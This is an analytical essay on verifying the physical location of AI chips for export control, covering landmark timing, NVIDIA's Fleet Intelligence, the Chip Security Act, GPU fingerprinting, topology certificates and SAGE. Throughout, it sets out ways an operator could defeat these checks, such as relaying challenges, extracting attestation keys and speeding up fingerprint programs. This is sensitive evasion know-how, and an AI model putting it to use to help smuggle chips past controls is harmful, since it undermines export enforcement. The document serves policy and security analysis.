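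A designer could leave the signature out of the timed exchange. G would immediately return a short value that depends on a secret only it holds, then sign a record of the exchange afterwards. But the challenge would still have to pass through the network card, the host's software and the PCIe link. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) reports a latency of about 500 nanoseconds for the PCIe link alone, which is the same delay a 50-metre relay adds.

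These delays change with the load on the server and the network, so the verifier can't subtract them as a constant. Repeating the challenge and keeping the fastest answer removes some of the variation. But to distinguish two racks 10 metres apart, the verifier would need to know a server's fastest possible response time to within a tenth of a microsecond. Even then, the operator could offset the delay a relay adds by replacing one network switch with a faster model.

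### Why country-level checks are feasible

An export-control official usually needs to know only which country a chip is in. Suppose G is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, where the verifier has a trusted server called a landmark. If G answers the landmark within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km, so it can't be in mainland China. A millisecond or two of variation doesn't change that conclusion.

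In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested how precisely they could locate rented servers using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of public measurement devices with published positions. For a server with an NVIDIA B200, 169 devices returned measurements. They discarded one because its reported time was impossibly short for its listed position. Using the rest, they placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The closest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means it was at most 79 km from the server.

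Results were less precise where landmarks were farther away. The researchers located a server with an older V100 to within 270 km of its declared site. For a server in Sofia, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the timing couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

An operator can't make a signal travel faster than light, but can add delay to make the verifier less certain of a chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a chip that should be in Gdansk but is in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away in Russia. A small delay would make the circle of possible locations cover both cities. The report therefore suggests a hard limit on response time, beyond which the regulator treats a chip as possibly being in a restricted country. This keeps operators from gaining by stalling, but also puts honest owners with poor connections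 under suspicion.

Private fibre is a problem if the verifier calibrates its time limits to the ordinary internet, where messages often take long detours, because an operator with a direct line could cover more distance in the same time. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre removes this advantage, though a radio link could still be faster. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would also cover radio, but IAPS's informal experiments suggested that more than half of legitimate chips might then fail because their connections are too slow.

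### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced software for locating GPUs, which it later named Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a monitoring program on each GPU server, and NVIDIA displays the collected data on a dashboard that groups servers by location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates location from GPU data and network delays. Use was optional, so a smuggler could decline, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

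NVIDIA has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November it announced a wider requirement for overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. They will have to use the software to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

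It is hard to judge how well the software would resist a relay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will check location. It also reports that the software includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. On an H100, an operator who controls the server may therefore be able to alter what the monitoring program reports.

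The proposed Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had diverted a chip to a restricted destination.

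The bill doesn't necessarily require timing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the committee's text, which also accepts periodic audits or inventories. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. In the Super Micro case, dummy servers allegedly fooled an audit, which supports that concern.

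By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

Supporters argue that timing is much harder to fake than GPS, which IAPS says an attacker can spoof with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals are also too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s, using ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)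 reports that Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could implement the bill's measures. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups also worry that foreign customers might see a tracked chip as a security risk and buy from Huawei instead.

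Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS originally estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, was $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. That is still small compared with the $1 billion of NVIDIA chips that the Financial Times reported had reached China illicitly in three months.

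The critics' objection to the testing is stronger. A demonstration with a cooperative owner can show that a chip can prove its true location, but not whether a smuggler could defeat the check. IAPS itself expects moderately and highly capable adversaries to find ways to manipulate delay-based checks.

### How an extracted key defeats timing

A time limit applies to whichever device holds the attestation key, even if that device is not G. If a smuggler extracts G's key and copies it to an ordinary computer in F, that computer can sign the challenge itself, possibly faster than G would. The verifier receives a valid signature within the limit because nothing has to travel to M.

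The memory-bus attacks of 2025 extracted keys from Intel CPUs, not from NVIDIA's GPUs. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that someone with physical access might be able to extract a GPU's key too, using tools such as focused ion beams or laser microscopes. They propose identifying the chip by small physical differences from manufacturing, which a smuggler can't copy as they could a key.

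The verifier would register each chip before its sale by running a fingerprinting program on it and recording the results. Later, it would have the chip run the program again, compare the new fingerprint with the recorded ones, and measure the response time. To prevent replay, the program would take a random number, called a seed, and produce a different fingerprint for each seed. The verifier would register many seeds, keep them secret, and use each one for only one check.

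The program makes parts of the GPU compete with one another:

1. The seed determines which thread, or strand of computation, takes part on each of the GPU's processing units, and how long each thread waits.
2. The threads race to read a shared counter and add one to it.
3. Each thread records the value it read, which shows its place in the race.
4. The program repeats the race over many rounds and combines the recorded values into a fingerprint.

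Small hardware differences affect who wins, so two GPUs of the same model produce different patterns. To compare fingerprints a and b, the verifier adds up the differences between their corresponding values:

D(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds (480 runs). They used eight of each set of ten runs for registration and the other two for verification. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of verification runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

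These results are promising for such a simple method, but the test was much easier than real enforcement. The program only had to pick the closest match among 24 known GPUs. A verifier would also have to decide how close a match must be to accept a chip, and reject chips it had never registered. At a 1.5% failure rate, the upper end of the confidence interval, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 false alarms in each round of checks. The tests also did not establish whether fingerprints stay the same after years of use, a change of temperature or transport by lorry.

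Registration would take some time but looks manageable. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. Weekly checks for five years would need about 260 seeds, so eight registration runs for each would take

260 × 8 × 2.9 ≈ 6,000 seconds,

or about 1.7 hours per GPU.

### What the fingerprint's run time costs

A fingerprint makes it hard to imitate G, but it doesn't stop F from forwarding the seed to G and returning the real fingerprint. Only the time limit can detect this relaying, and the long run time makes the limit much less precise.

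Suppose the verifier expects the program to take p seconds, and the operator finds a way to run it faster by a fraction s. This frees s × p seconds for the relay, so the operator can move the chip as far as

d = v × s × p / 2.

With p = 2.9 seconds and a speed-up of 1%, the operator gains 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 km, which is farther than from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. To keep the possible distance below 100 km, the verifier would have to be sure that nobody could speed up the program by more than about 0.03%.

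Overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) or a better-written program might save more than that. Tee and Happel recognise both risks and say people would need to try repeatedly to break their program before relying on it. They developed it by trial and error because NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of its GPUs, so they can't show that it is the fastest possible version.

A shorter program would limit relaying to shorter distances. If it took 29 milliseconds, a 1% speed-up would leave time to relay over only 29 km. But fewer races would probably make the fingerprint noisier, and Tee and Happel don't report how accurate a much shorter run would be.

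The verifier also needs the same reply to establish both the chip's identity and its distance. If the verifier timed a signed reply and checked the fingerprint separately, a smuggler with G's key could have the decoy in F sign the timed reply, then forward the seed to G and take as long as necessary to return the fingerprint.

### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay's certificates have this weakness. Their program measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to read from different regions of memory. These timings give a map of the chip's internal layout, which serves as its fingerprint. A short certificate combines hashes of the timing data, the program and the network measurements, and a verifier can check it without a GPU.

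The map was very stable, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, an NVIDIA graphics card. The program also reliably distinguished types of GPU. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reading across the join took 30 cycles longer, while a V100 showed no such division. A customer could use this to check that a provider had supplied the GPU model on the invoice.

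The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is weaker. Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in telling two GPUs apart, but the two were different models with different numbers of processing units. They didn't compare GPUs of the same model, and rely on earlier research for the claim that these can be told apart. An export-control official would need to distinguish thousands of H100s from one another.

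The fingerprint prevents one kind of relay but not another, although they argue that it prevents relays in general. If a smuggled chip abroad forwards its challenge to a different GPU in an approved country, that GPU's map won't match the registered one. But if F forwards the request to G, G returns the right map. The location measurements don't expose this relay because they time replies from the server's network connection rather than from the GPU, so F can answer them locally while G produces the map in another country. Hashing the two results together shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but it doesn't show that they came from the same place.

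An owner might not even need G to be online. The map is meant to stay the same, so the owner could record it once and construct later answers from it. Tee and Happel's seeds prevent this reuse. The certificates are therefore more useful to a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper GPU than to an official who suspects the owner of smuggling.

### SAGE and timed computation

SAGE, from 2023, times the GPU's own answer. It is meant to establish trust in NVIDIA's A100, which is a generation older than the H100 and has no confidential mode. The verifier runs in an SGX enclave, a protected program on the same server's CPU, to avoid the variable delays of the internet.

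The enclave sends the GPU a random challenge, and the GPU uses it to compute a checksum over the code it is running. The checksum computation keeps the whole GPU busy, so an attacker who adds even one instruction to its main loop slows it down. Over 100 runs, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the detection threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction in the loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold.

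This was the fastest version of the program, and it lacked a feature the design needs to defend against attackers who run altered code from another part of memory. Adding that feature left the GPU at 75% of its peak speed, which gives an attacker some spare capacity for extra computation.

SAGE can detect a live relay if the remote GPU is far enough away. SAGE recommends keeping the margin for error smaller than the network delay. In its test the margin was 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 milliseconds, so a relay of up to about 225 km could go unnoticed even without a faster GPU at the other end.

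SAGE doesn't prevent one A100 from imitating another, because the checksum doesn't depend on any physical feature or secret of a particular chip. An equally fast A100 in the next rack would give the same answer, and so would G if someone had moved the whole server, including the enclave, to another country. SAGE is meant to stop remote attackers who have taken over a server's software, and its threat model excludes physical attacks on SGX. An operator who extracted the CPU's attestation key could forge the enclave's report without timing any GPU.
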